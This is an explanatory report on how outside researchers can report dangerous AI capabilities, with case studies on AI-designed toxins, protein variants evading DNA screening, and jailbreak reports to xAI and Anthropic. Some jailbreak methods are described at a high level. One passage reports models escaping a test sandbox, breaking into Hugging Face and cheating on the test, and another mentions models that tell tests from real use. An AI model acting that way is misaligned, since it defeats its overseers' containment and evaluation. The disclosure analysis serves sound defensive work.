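# Reporting channels for independent researchers who find dangerous capabilities in AI models

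## Who finds dangerous capabilities, and whom they could tell

A dangerous capability of an AI model is an ability that could materially help someone cause mass harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. Some writers call it a dual-use capability because the same skill often has peaceful uses. AI companies and some governments test models for such capabilities before release. People with no tie to either, such as university researchers, security specialists and hobbyists, also find them. Reporting channels let any of these people pass a finding to someone who can reduce the danger. Software security has had such channels since 1988. Those for AI models are fragmented, and an outsider often has no obvious person to tell.

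For a little over a year, the United States had an official description of dangerous capabilities in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order covered models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety, and it gave three examples. A model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons; enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in many targets; or evade human control through deception or obfuscation. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records, which ended a duty on companies to report certain test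 results to the government. The three categories still match what official testers look for. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) presents its results under chemistry and biology, cyber, and autonomy.

The order did not say how to measure "substantially" or "serious", and better wording alone would not have solved the problem, because what a model enables depends on who is using it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* explains that a dangerous-capability test measures what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish. Advice that tells a virologist nothing new may help a novice a great deal. The most direct evidence is an uplift study, which compares people who attempt a task with the model to people who have, say, only the internet. Many outsiders will have only a transcript of a chatbot answering an alarming question,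 which is much weaker evidence because the answer may be wrong or already in a library book.

### Capability, jailbreak, vulnerability, incident

People who report problems with AI models often confuse capabilities, jailbreaks, vulnerabilities and incidents, which call for different responses. Suppose a chatbot can work out how to break into a water utility's control computers. That is a capability, and the chatbot has it whether or not anyone asks for the plan. The developer has trained the chatbot to refuse such requests, but a user gets the plan anyway by presenting the request as a scene in a novel. That request is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. The plan works only because a programming mistake in the utility's software lets strangers in. The mistake is a vulnerability, a weakness in software, hardware or configuration that someone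 can exploit, and it was there before the chatbot existed. If somebody then carries out the plan and cuts off the water supply, that is an incident.

The software's maker can fix the flaw, and the chatbot's developer can train it to refuse requests framed as a novel. After both repairs, the chatbot still has the skill and may apply it to another utility's software. A report that describes only the jailbreak can therefore lead to a quick fix that leaves the dangerous capability in place. Some jailbreaks reveal no dangerous capability, such as one that only makes a chatbot swear.

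These terms are used less neatly in practice than in the example. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in any system that a malicious actor could exploit, which would cover the chatbot's credulity about novels. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) defines incidents to include real-world events that led to loss or a policy breach, as well as those that led to harm. Its broadest term is "flaw," which covers any condition or behavior that allows a breach of a safety or security policy, whether or not harm has followed. Someone who finds a dangerous capability may reasonably wonder whether it belongs on a form headed "vulnerability report."

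Capability also differs from misalignment, which is a model's failure to behave as its developers and users intend. A model that obediently helps a poisoner is dangerous without being misaligned. The two can coincide, as in an incident that CSIS recounts. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test of their cybersecurity capabilities, models had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

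### The finders

Whoever first identifies a dangerous capability is its finder, and what a finder can do next depends heavily on where he or she works.

Developers' own staff see a model first. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Employees have the company's permission to probe the model and can take such a result to the people who decide on release. But many have signed non-disclosure agreements that limit what they may say outside the company, and an employee who goes to the authorities over the company's objection is a whistleblower, whose protection depends on the statute.

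Developers also hire outside testers, such as METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which has tested models with OpenAI and Anthropic. A contract gives such a tester a named contact and permission to test. However, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means. Contracted testers can be bound to secrecy much as employees are, and if they think a finding is serious and the company disagrees, there is no settled procedure for deciding who is right.

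Government evaluators are closest to the agencies that would have to respond to a threat. In the United States, the evaluator is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the Commerce Department. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also from the Associated Press, describes a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. In August 2026, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not released the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outside researchers have little recent American material showing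 what the government would count as a dangerous result.

Independent researchers are the remaining group and have the least support. In this report, they are people who test a model without being employed or contracted by its developer. They matter because testing before release misses things. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected until after release. Independent researchers also bring knowledge that a developer may lack, and they have no stake in the release date.

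Independent researchers have no contract with the developer beyond the terms of service that every user accepts, and those terms may forbid the testing that produced the finding. Their legal protection depends largely on whether the developer has offered a safe harbor, a promise not to pursue researchers who act in good faith and follow stated rules. Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers who study AI flaws did not know which reporting options existed. Developers often keep two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, which confuses even experienced people. Unlike most employees and contractors, independent researchers can publish at will. Many jailbreaks end up on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, and Longpre and colleagues attribute this partly to reporting channels that are hard to find.

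### How software security handles its reports

Security researchers faced a similar problem in November 1988, when a self-copying program, the Morris worm, hit about 6,000 computers on the early internet. Two researchers spent 72 hours answering queries and coordinating the teams at Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that were trying to stop it (*Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988*, Claims Journal, 2015). They agreed they never wanted to do it again, and one of them, Scherlis, wrote a memo proposing a permanent "National Computer Infection Action Team".

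The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (1988), announced the permanent team that December, named it the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), and placed its coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. DARPA reasoned that computer systems had become too varied for any single organization to maintain the expertise to respond alone. The center would therefore maintain contacts among technical experts, site managers, companies, government officials and investigators, and put them in touch quickly. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has handled reports of software weaknesses ever since. It is the standard example of a coordinator, a body that receives reports, sorts them and passes them to those who can act.

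It follows the practice of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. For example, a researcher might find the mistake in the water utility's software before any criminal does.

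1. The researcher writes to the company that makes the software, the vendor. If that leads nowhere, the researcher can ask CERT/CC for help.
2. CERT/CC tries to verify the report and decides whether to take the case. It turns down some valid reports because the weakness is minor or staff are short.
3. If it accepts, it contacts the vendor and plans a publication date, typically 45 days after its first attempt at contact. Until then the matter is under embargo.
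4. The vendor develops and tests a patch, with CERT/CC's help if necessary, and the researcher confirms that it works. Where possible, other companies that build the same software into their products get the patch privately.
5. A week or two before publication, CERT/CC shows the vendor and the researcher a draft of the public notice. The weakness receives a number in a common catalog, the CVE list.
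6. The notice appears, with instructions for obtaining the patch. The utility still has to install it, and remains exposed until it does.

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC puts pressure on vendors by normally publishing vulnerabilities after 45 days, whether or not the vendor has produced a patch. It argues that a fixed deadline is safer than indefinite silence, because finders who see no responsible outlet often feel they must go public to make a vendor act. It also thinks 45 days is hard enough for a large organization to meet and sees no benefit in a shorter limit. Researchers can ask CERT/CC to withhold their names from the vendor, and it tells them they remain free to disclose their own findings at any time.

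Governments now recommend coordinated vulnerability disclosure to every software supplier. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with the National Security Agency and partners in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. The guide advises suppliers to acknowledge a report within two or three business days, offer a safe harbor and consider accepting anonymous reports. It also warns against long embargoes, because attackers may find the same weakness on their own, and against embargoes with many participants, because any of them may leak.

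### Where a dangerous capability fits badly

CERT/CC describes the goal of coordination as "producing a patch which fixes the vulnerability". A dangerous capability may have no patch. If someone reports that a chatbot can plan break-ins at water utilities, its developer can block the known jailbreak, filter the chatbot's answers, restrict who may use it or withdraw it. These steps may be worth taking, but all except withdrawal leave the skill in place, and engineers may want that skill to secure the same systems. A rival company's chatbot may have it too. Much of the protection then depends on people who have never used the model. Utilities can harden their computers, and for biological threats, companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers ask for. A programming mistake may need only one vendor to fix it, but a capability can have many defenders, meaning anyone who can reduce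 the harm after a report.

CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* acknowledges that knowledge of a vulnerability can favor attackers if the people running the software cannot reduce the risk. In software, a patch usually gives them a way to do so. For a dangerous capability, there may be no fix for years, and a notice on day 45 would tell attackers which model to use while giving defenders little to install. CERT/CC extends its schedule when a remedy requires changes to technical standards, and it may decide not to publish at all. A coordinator could handle capabilities by broadening those exceptions, but they would have to cover a large share of its cases. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee concluded in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that machine learning needs its own disclosure process.

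The evidence needed for a report can also be dangerous. A good software report includes a proof of concept, which demonstrates that the weakness is real, and CISA asks researchers to keep it to the minimum. For a dangerous capability, the demonstration is the model's output, which may be usable instructions for a weapon if the finder is right. A more complete report is easier to verify but can do more harm if it reaches the wrong person. CERT/CC shares reports before publication with trusted parties who can contribute to a solution, including vendors, outside experts and operators of critical infrastructure. This practice is sensible for programming mistakes but would be alarming for weapon instructions. Software exploits are hazardous too, but they lose most of their value once users have installed the patch, while working weapon instructions remain useful. In some cases, it may also be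 a crime to possess the material, pass it on or test whether the instructions work.

### Models that nobody can recall

Both difficulties are worst for open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Some developers keep the weights private and offer the model only through a website or a paid connection, so a correction on the company's servers reaches every user. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. These models are often called "open source", though most are released without their training code and data. Bengio and colleagues write that open release has benefits, such as letting many more people study a model and find its faults, but that it is irreversible. Users can remove the safeguards through further training, no one can make them install an update, and copies remain after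 a hosting site removes the original. In February 2026 they estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. A capability that a company's own testers find in a closed model may therefore be available to hobbyists a year later, with nobody monitoring how they use it.

Suppose such a hobbyist, working at home, gets what looks like competent help with a biological weapon from a downloaded model. The developer may have published an address for reports, but it cannot recall a model that has already been downloaded. The hosting site can remove its copy. CERT/CC runs a confidential reporting process, but it is built around software and patches. CAISI tests models for the American government, and a health agency or a DNA company might be able to act on the warning if it reached the right person. A post on social media would reach all of these organizations,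 but also the public. The hobbyist has to decide whom to tell, in what order, and how much evidence to include.

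## Case reports: what finders did when they had something to report

Four cases between 2021 and 2026 are publicly documented well enough to trace from discovery to response. The finders were the staff of a small drug company, a team led by Microsoft's chief scientific officer, a research manager at an AI safety program, and researchers at Amazon and other companies. Three of the four findings reached a government, each by a different route.

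### Collaborations Pharmaceuticals

In 2020, Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to explain at a conference how someone might misuse AI for drug discovery. The laboratory holds the conference every two years to discuss new science that might affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in Raleigh, North Carolina, searches for drugs for rare and infectious diseases. Its scientists had never considered how the technology might be misused. They worked on computers and thought of security as a matter for laboratories that handled germs or poisons.

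Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes how Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, then set their software, MegaSyn, to look for toxic molecules. MegaSyn proposes molecules that might make good medicines and normally avoids those it predicts to be toxic. They left it running overnight on a 2015 Mac, and in less than six hours it produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many unfamiliar molecules, some of which the software predicted to be more toxic than VX.

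All 40,000 molecules are predictions. Nobody made any of them, and the scientists did not check whether a chemist could. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefense at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programs had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may fail in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that a quick supply of candidates could still speed up work on a weapon. The experiment could not settle this disagreement because it did not measure how much the software would help someone make a weapon.

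Ekins and Urbina wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line by running the program. They decided not to narrow down the list or test anything on it, and they presented the work at the Spiez conference in 2021. They then wrote a commentary with two specialists in weapons control, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. Invernizzi contributed in a personal capacity. Ekins records in his slides for a later talk, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, that Spiez reviewed and approved the text before the authors submitted it to *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The authors had already left out sensitive details, and the editor and reviewers removed more. Publication took five months, and the journal released the commentary by accident before telling the authors.

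The first dated contact with American officials on Ekins's list came after that, in March 2022, with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the National Security Council. The list also includes a talk in June to the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, an invitation in August from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's office for countering weapons of mass destruction, and an undated telephone call with the FBI. Neither Ekins nor Scientific American mentions an approach to the American government before publication. The company could consult a government laboratory in Switzerland because that laboratory had posed the question. A chemist who ran the same experiment out of curiosity would have had no such contact.

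The commentary was in effect the company's report to Washington, made public at the same time. Ekins has since had mixed views about publishing it. In the slides, he credits publication with bringing more attention to the problem but asks whether it should have happened at all, and he advises scientists to weigh the risks before starting such work.

The commentary also proposed a reporting channel. King's College London's summary of the recommendations includes a reporting structure or hotline to the authorities, for lapses and for cases in which someone is developing toxic molecules for purposes other than medicine. The suggestion was brief and tentative, and it did not specify who would run the hotline. Ekins and Urbina had learned that a common kind of software could do something alarming. The proposed hotline would not obviously have covered that discovery, since they had no mistake or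 person to report.

### Microsoft's Paraphrase Project

Biologists who need a particular stretch of DNA usually buy it from a company that makes DNA to order. These companies screen the orders with software to catch anyone trying to buy the genes for a toxin or a dangerous virus. In the fall of 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a workshop on AI and biosecurity and wanted a concrete problem for the participants. He asked Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist trained in protein engineering, whether free AI tools for designing proteins could rewrite a toxin so that the screening software would no longer recognize it.

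Wittmann used such tools to generate thousands of variants of the poison ricin on a computer. To find out whether real screening systems would catch them, the pair went directly to the chief executives and chief scientists of two large DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. Horvitz recalled in a Microsoft Research podcast that Twist's chief executive quickly passed the request to James Diggans, who ran the company's biosecurity program. Diggans remembered being grateful and excited. The variants went through both companies' screening undetected. *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, gives the number of companies as four, which is also the number that took part in the larger study that followed.

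Horvitz and Wittmann described the result in a technical report, which Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project* dates to October 27, 2023. They did not publish it, but showed it to a few people they trusted, including some in government whom Horvitz knew through earlier work with OSTP. A biosecurity official there called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, borrowing the term for a software weakness that defenders do not yet know about. The Tech reports a similar contact with Greg McKelvey Jr., described as the biosecurity lead of the National Security Council, who brought the paper to the workshop and advised Horvitz against distributing it. Whichever office the advice came from, the finders got it in person within weeks of the discovery, from an official who had read the report.

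Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, then asked whom the group could safely tell and how dangerous the information was. He had tried 10,000 of the variants on his team's own product, and almost all had passed the screening. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's head of security, and the group modeled itself on a computer emergency response team like the one at Carnegie Mellon. A small number of people would work on a fix in confidence and tell the wider industry when they had one.

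Wittmann told Microsoft Research that the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two. The patch dealt with ricin, and the team did not know whether it would work for anything else. Diggans, Beal and others listed 72 proteins (62 toxins and ten viral proteins), and Wittmann generated more than 70,000 variants of them for the software makers to test against. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, this discreet phase lasted ten months. In about July 2024, the team disclosed the weakness and the patch together to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade body that now has more than 40 members in ten countries.

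No single number captures the improvement, because the published rates cover different sets of variants. Many of the rewritten proteins would probably do nothing, and missing those matters little. The team's December 2024 preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues), reports that the patched tools caught on average 97 percent of the variants that computer predictions rated more likely to work like the original. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) gives an average of 72 percent across all variants after the upgrades.

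Before the patches, results depended heavily on the tool. Ticong reports that one platform flagged only about 23 percent of the variants and that in some cases detection of rewritten ricin fell to zero. Schneier, in *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*, reports that two of the four screening programs did fairly well from the start, one had uneven results and one let most variants through. Three of the four received updates. The 23 percent figure is for a single tool, so comparing it with either of the later averages would exaggerate the gain.

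The team made none of the proteins, so all these rates rest on predictions about which variants would be harmful. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins, said in *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025), an NPR story published by Michigan Public, that laboratory tests would be an important reality check but that the treaties against biological weapons might rule them out. A finder in this field may therefore be unable to prove how serious a finding is, even with Microsoft's resources.

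Fixing the software took less time than deciding what to publish. Wittmann estimated that the team wrote its first paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent between a year and a half and two years deciding what it should contain. Some experts told the team that nobody could build defenses without the details, while others said such details should never be published. The journal *Science* rejected the first submission because, according to The Tech, the description was too vague for other scientists to reproduce the work. Horvitz pointed out that the team wanted to prevent the wrong people from reproducing it.

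The compromise was to publish the paper but restrict access to the sensitive material. *Science* published it on October 2, 2025, and a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), decides who may see what was withheld. The authors sorted that material into three tiers by how much each might help someone who wanted to do harm. The lowest holds the rewritten sequences, the next adds the record of which ones the screening tools caught, and the highest holds the computer code. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said in the Microsoft Research podcast that most people with a recognized institution and a reason should get access, and that anyone IBBIS turns away will receive the reasons and can contest them. Horvitz told NPR that no scientific publication had used such an arrangement before. The arrangement protects the dangerous details only from publication onward,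 and for the months before that the authors relied on the discretion of people they knew.

Much of this would be hard for another finder to copy. Horvitz could get an answer from a company's chief executive, had worked with the White House science office and could ask Microsoft's security staff for advice. Alexanian hopes to build a channel for AI developers to give the people who need to respond a warning before a paper comes out, and in the podcast invited anyone with a similar problem to get in touch.

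The project is nonetheless encouraging for models that nobody can recall. The protein-design tools were open source, and the team made no attempt to withdraw them. Instead, the DNA companies reduced the danger at the point where a design becomes physical. It helped that these companies already had a trade body and that their defense was software they could update. Other dangerous capabilities may have no such choke point, and even here, Ticong notes, some DNA sellers do not screen orders at all. Diggans expects the work to date quickly and would like the study repeated every six months with newer design tools.

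### An email to xAI

Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, was in a weaker position to report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper had a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests rather than only a few, for a model made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes what happened to the report. Adam Gleave, the co-author, runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several large developers.

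Barton-Cooper used the company's designated reporting route. Its bounty program, which pays outsiders for reports of security weaknesses, excludes problems with model behavior and directs people to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper emailed that address screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. In August 2026, ten months later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that the only response had been an automated reply.

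This account gives only one side, and an automated reply does not prove that nobody read the message. Staff at xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, may have blocked the jailbreak without telling the person who reported it. No one has publicly assessed whether the guidance would have worked. But the finder could not learn any of this either. An acknowledgment from a person would have confirmed that the warning had arrived. Without one, a finder has to guess whether to wait, write again or go elsewhere, and meanwhile the jailbreak may still be working.

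Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from answering. Acknowledging a warning creates a record that a victim's lawyers could later use to show negligence. They offer no direct evidence that this explains xAI's silence, and an understaffed or badly organized inbox would produce the same result.

Gleave has had a different experience, because developers already know FAR.AI and its staff know people inside the companies. Both authors have had to contact members of the relevant teams personally to get attention for a finding. Gleave reports that even then, companies dispute how serious a problem is, decide for themselves when to fix it and give no guarantee that they will act. The article mentions no attempt to take the xAI finding to a government.

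### Claude Fable 5

Eight months after that email, a jailbreak report led the American government to force Claude Fable 5, a leading model, off the market. Fable 5 is a restricted version of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. Anthropic had added safeguards to Fable 5 to keep the public from using those skills for attacks. The main events, all in 2026, were as follows.

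- June 9: Anthropic releases Fable 5, a date given in The Executive Brief's *Andy Jassy tipped Scott Bessent, and Howard Lutnick pulled Anthropic’s frontier models*.
- June 9 to 12: Reports reach American officials that researchers at Amazon and several other companies have jailbroken the model, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.
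- June 12, 5:21 p.m. Eastern time: Anthropic receives an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. It bars all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, and makes no exception for Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announces that the company must therefore disable both models for every customer.
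- June 13: News outlets, following the *Wall Street Journal*, identify Amazon as the source of the report that alarmed the government.
- June 26: Talks between Anthropic and the government continue, and CNAS notes that Fable 5 is still unavailable.
- July 1: Anthropic restores customers' access to Fable 5, as *Fable’s Return and Fallout* records.

The government acted three days after the launch, and customers lost access to the model for nearly three weeks. CNAS and the law firm Greenberg Traurig both describe the directive as the first of its kind for an AI model.

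The best-documented report is Amazon's. SiliconANGLE, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials to say that the company's researchers had obtained information from Fable 5 that could be useful in cyberattacks. Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) draws on the same newspaper but describes a meeting, after which President Trump approved the restrictions. The Executive Brief, citing two people familiar with Amazon, adds that Jassy raised the matter with Bessent after a scheduled White House call. The accounts differ on the details, but all say that Jassy spoke to Bessent, and none describes the report passing through a government office set up to receive such reports. It is unclear how the other companies' reports reached Washington,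 and CNAS does not name the companies.

Amazon has not confirmed any of this. A spokesperson told Ma (*‘It’s not a jailbreak’*, 2026) that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not discuss those conversations.

It is also unclear whether Amazon gave Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, as coordinated vulnerability disclosure would require. CNAS writes that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable the model, which implies that the company had some warning. Anthropic acknowledges that people had disclosed potential jailbreaks to it, which it calls harmless or minor, but does not say in its statement when it learned of the one behind the directive or who passed it on. The timing matters because Anthropic had little opportunity to respond if the warning came only hours before the directive,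 while a warning of several days would make the government's impatience easier to understand.

Anthropic argued that the finding did not justify the government's response. According to its statement, the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. Anthropic reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the directive. It said the flaws in the demonstration were few, minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic added that no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so recalling models on such grounds would halt new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process based on technical facts.

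The government made much less of its reasoning public. Its letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the security concern. CNAS quotes the administration as describing the finding as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". That phrase describes the finder's reputation, and outsiders could not use it to judge how dangerous the finding was.

Anthropic showed a copy of the research to one outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and has advised the government on export controls. Ma reports that Moussouris said it was not a jailbreak and that defenders need the abilities it demonstrated. But Moussouris also told the Washington Examiner that Amazon's researchers were trying to get around Fable's guardrails so that the underlying Mythos model would find vulnerabilities. Most people would call that a jailbreak if the guardrails were meant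 to refuse such requests. Moussouris's case is stronger on the question of harm. The researchers tried their method on known weaknesses and on code in which they had planted mistakes, and the paper discussed no new weakness in real software. The output could help someone develop an attack, but security teams produce the same kind of material to test their patches. Moussouris judged that officials had misread the paper because they lacked experts who knew how much defense resembles attack.

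Anthropic chose this reviewer, and the government may have had information from the other companies that Moussouris did not see. Fable's safeguards were also weaker than the dispute over one paper might suggest. According to CNAS, Anthropic wrote in its own documentation for the model that Britain's AI Security Institute had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and had extended it within days to longer tasks that the model carries out by itself. Anthropic nevertheless maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. On the public evidence, the Amazon finding looks minor, but it is still unclear whether the government's overall concern was minor too.

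The episode may also affect later finders. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, warned that AI companies might become less willing to discuss possible weaknesses with the government, since Anthropic had been open about the risks of Mythos and had suffered for it. Outside researchers could become wary too, since a report to the government might lead to nothing or to the withdrawal of a product with hundreds of millions of users. Reporting did become easier in one respect, because Anthropic later opened a program through which anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

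### Who had contacts, and who is missing

According to Barton-Cooper, the report about xAI's model concerned a method that defeated safeguards generally and had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and it received only an automated reply. According to Anthropic, the report about Fable 5 concerned a narrow way of finding minor bugs that were already public, and it reached the president within three days. Both descriptions come from interested parties, so they do not prove that the less dangerous finding got the stronger response. But the difference is hard to explain without considering who made each report and whom they could call.

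Personal contacts were involved in each important step of the cases that drew a response. Spiez Laboratory had invited Ekins to speak. Twist's chief executive knew which employee should hear from Horvitz, and Jassy could raise a concern directly with the Treasury secretary. Four cases are too few to show how much these contacts mattered compared with the other differences between the cases. Microsoft, for instance, brought data that the DNA companies could run through their own software and a problem they could fix. An unknown researcher with the same data might also have got a response if the message had reached Diggans.

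None of these cases involved an academic or a hobbyist who found a weapons-relevant ability in an open-weight model and tried to tell a government. The Paraphrase Project comes closest, because its tools were free to download and its team warned the White House, but they did so from a senior position at one of the world's largest companies. Barton-Cooper had no such position, but the model in that case belonged to a company that could still change it.

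Case reports also cannot show how many findings never reached anyone. Each of these four became public because a participant published it or because the government's reaction was impossible to hide. The Paraphrase team kept its discovery from the public for more than a year, so other private reports may have succeeded without any public record. Failures can also go unrecorded, since a finder who looks for an address, does not find one and gives up has no reason to write about it. To estimate how often that happens, someone has to ask researchers what they found and whom they told, or send reports through the existing channels and record the responses.

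## Surveys and trials of the channels that exist

The most detailed comparison of AI reporting channels comes from Longpre and colleagues, who developed FLARE-AI, an online tool for reporting flaws. They compared 12 existing systems field by field. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including nine people at AI developers, 14 academics, four people at bodies that coordinate the handling of software vulnerabilities and three at companies that run bug bounties. The security researchers among these experts used early versions of FLARE-AI to report flaws they had already found.

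The comparison covers what each form asks for and what its operator promises. Longpre and colleagues did not send test reports through the 12 systems and time the replies, so a system that compares well may still leave reports unread. The experts included no one from a health agency, a DNA company or the police, who might have explained what they would need from a report about weapons.

### Twelve systems, field by field

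Four of the systems belong to AI developers, and each takes reports only about its developer's products. The other eight take reports about any AI system. The table's closest category to a dangerous capability is a hazard, meaning a set of conditions that may lead to an incident.

| System | Covers | Accepts | Fields (required) | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, HackerOne form | Own products | Vulnerabilities | 9–20 (5) | Yes |
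| Google, AI bounty form | Own products | Vulnerabilities | 10–12 (8–9) | No |
| OpenAI, content form | Own products | Safety incidents | 12–15 (6–9) | No |
| OpenAI, Bugcrowd form | Own products | Vulnerabilities | 7 (4) | No |
| CERT/CC | Any | Vulnerabilities | 23–29 (13) | Yes |
| CISA | Any | Security incidents | 28–45 (18–20) | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | Incidents | 53 (15) | No |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Any | Vulnerabilities, hazards | 13–19 (6) | No |
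| Mozilla 0DIN | Any | Vulnerabilities, hazards, some incidents | 10 (9) | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any | All three | 19 (7) | Yes |
| AIAAIC Repository | Any | All three | 10 (9) | No |
| OECD framework | Any | All three | 29 (7) | No |

Three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports, nine had some route to public disclosure, and eight shared or coordinated reports with other organizations. One of the three that allowed anonymity was Anthropic's form on HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programs for other firms. Anthropic has since closed that program and directed people with reports to its main bug bounty.

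None of the 12 systems was at once private, anonymous and clearly open to reports of a dangerous capability in someone else's model. A hobbyist who has obtained help with a biological weapon from a downloaded model, for example, could use a developer's form only if that developer made the model. CISA and MITRE, a nonprofit that collects cases of attacks on AI systems, take reports of incidents, and none has occurred yet. CERT/CC would take an anonymous report about any system, but its form is for vulnerabilities. Five systems accept reports of hazards in any model. Three of them are public databases, which are a poor place for weapon instructions. The fourth, the OECD's framework, had not opened to public submissions. The fifth, Mozilla's bounty platform for AI flaws, 0DIN, coordinates with the affected companies but did not take anonymous reports.

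Longpre and colleagues group the shortcomings they found into five design problems.

Many AI researchers did not know about the developers' reporting routes, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE, which software security experts know well. Researchers were also unsure whether they could stay anonymous or publish, and who else would see the report. The study gives no percentages, so it shows that this confusion exists but not how common it is.

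A researcher who reports to several organizations has to describe the same observation in several sets of categories. Google's bounty program distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack, accepts three, and sends complaints about content elsewhere. Several of OpenAI's reporting routes may cover the same problem. The AI Incident Database adopted an existing scheme for classifying harms, while AIAAIC and the OECD each wrote their own.

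The reporting forms ranged from seven fields, on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form, to 53, on MITRE's. Long forms discourage reporters, but recipients need details that short forms leave out. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they needed to know the model's version, the reporter's location, and whether the reporter reached the model through a website, a paid API or another company's product. Most forms had a field only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box. Some developers also wanted a way to identify the conversation so they could find it in their logs. When a hobbyist runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer has no log, so the useful details would be which copy of the model the hobbyist downloaded and whether anyone had altered it.

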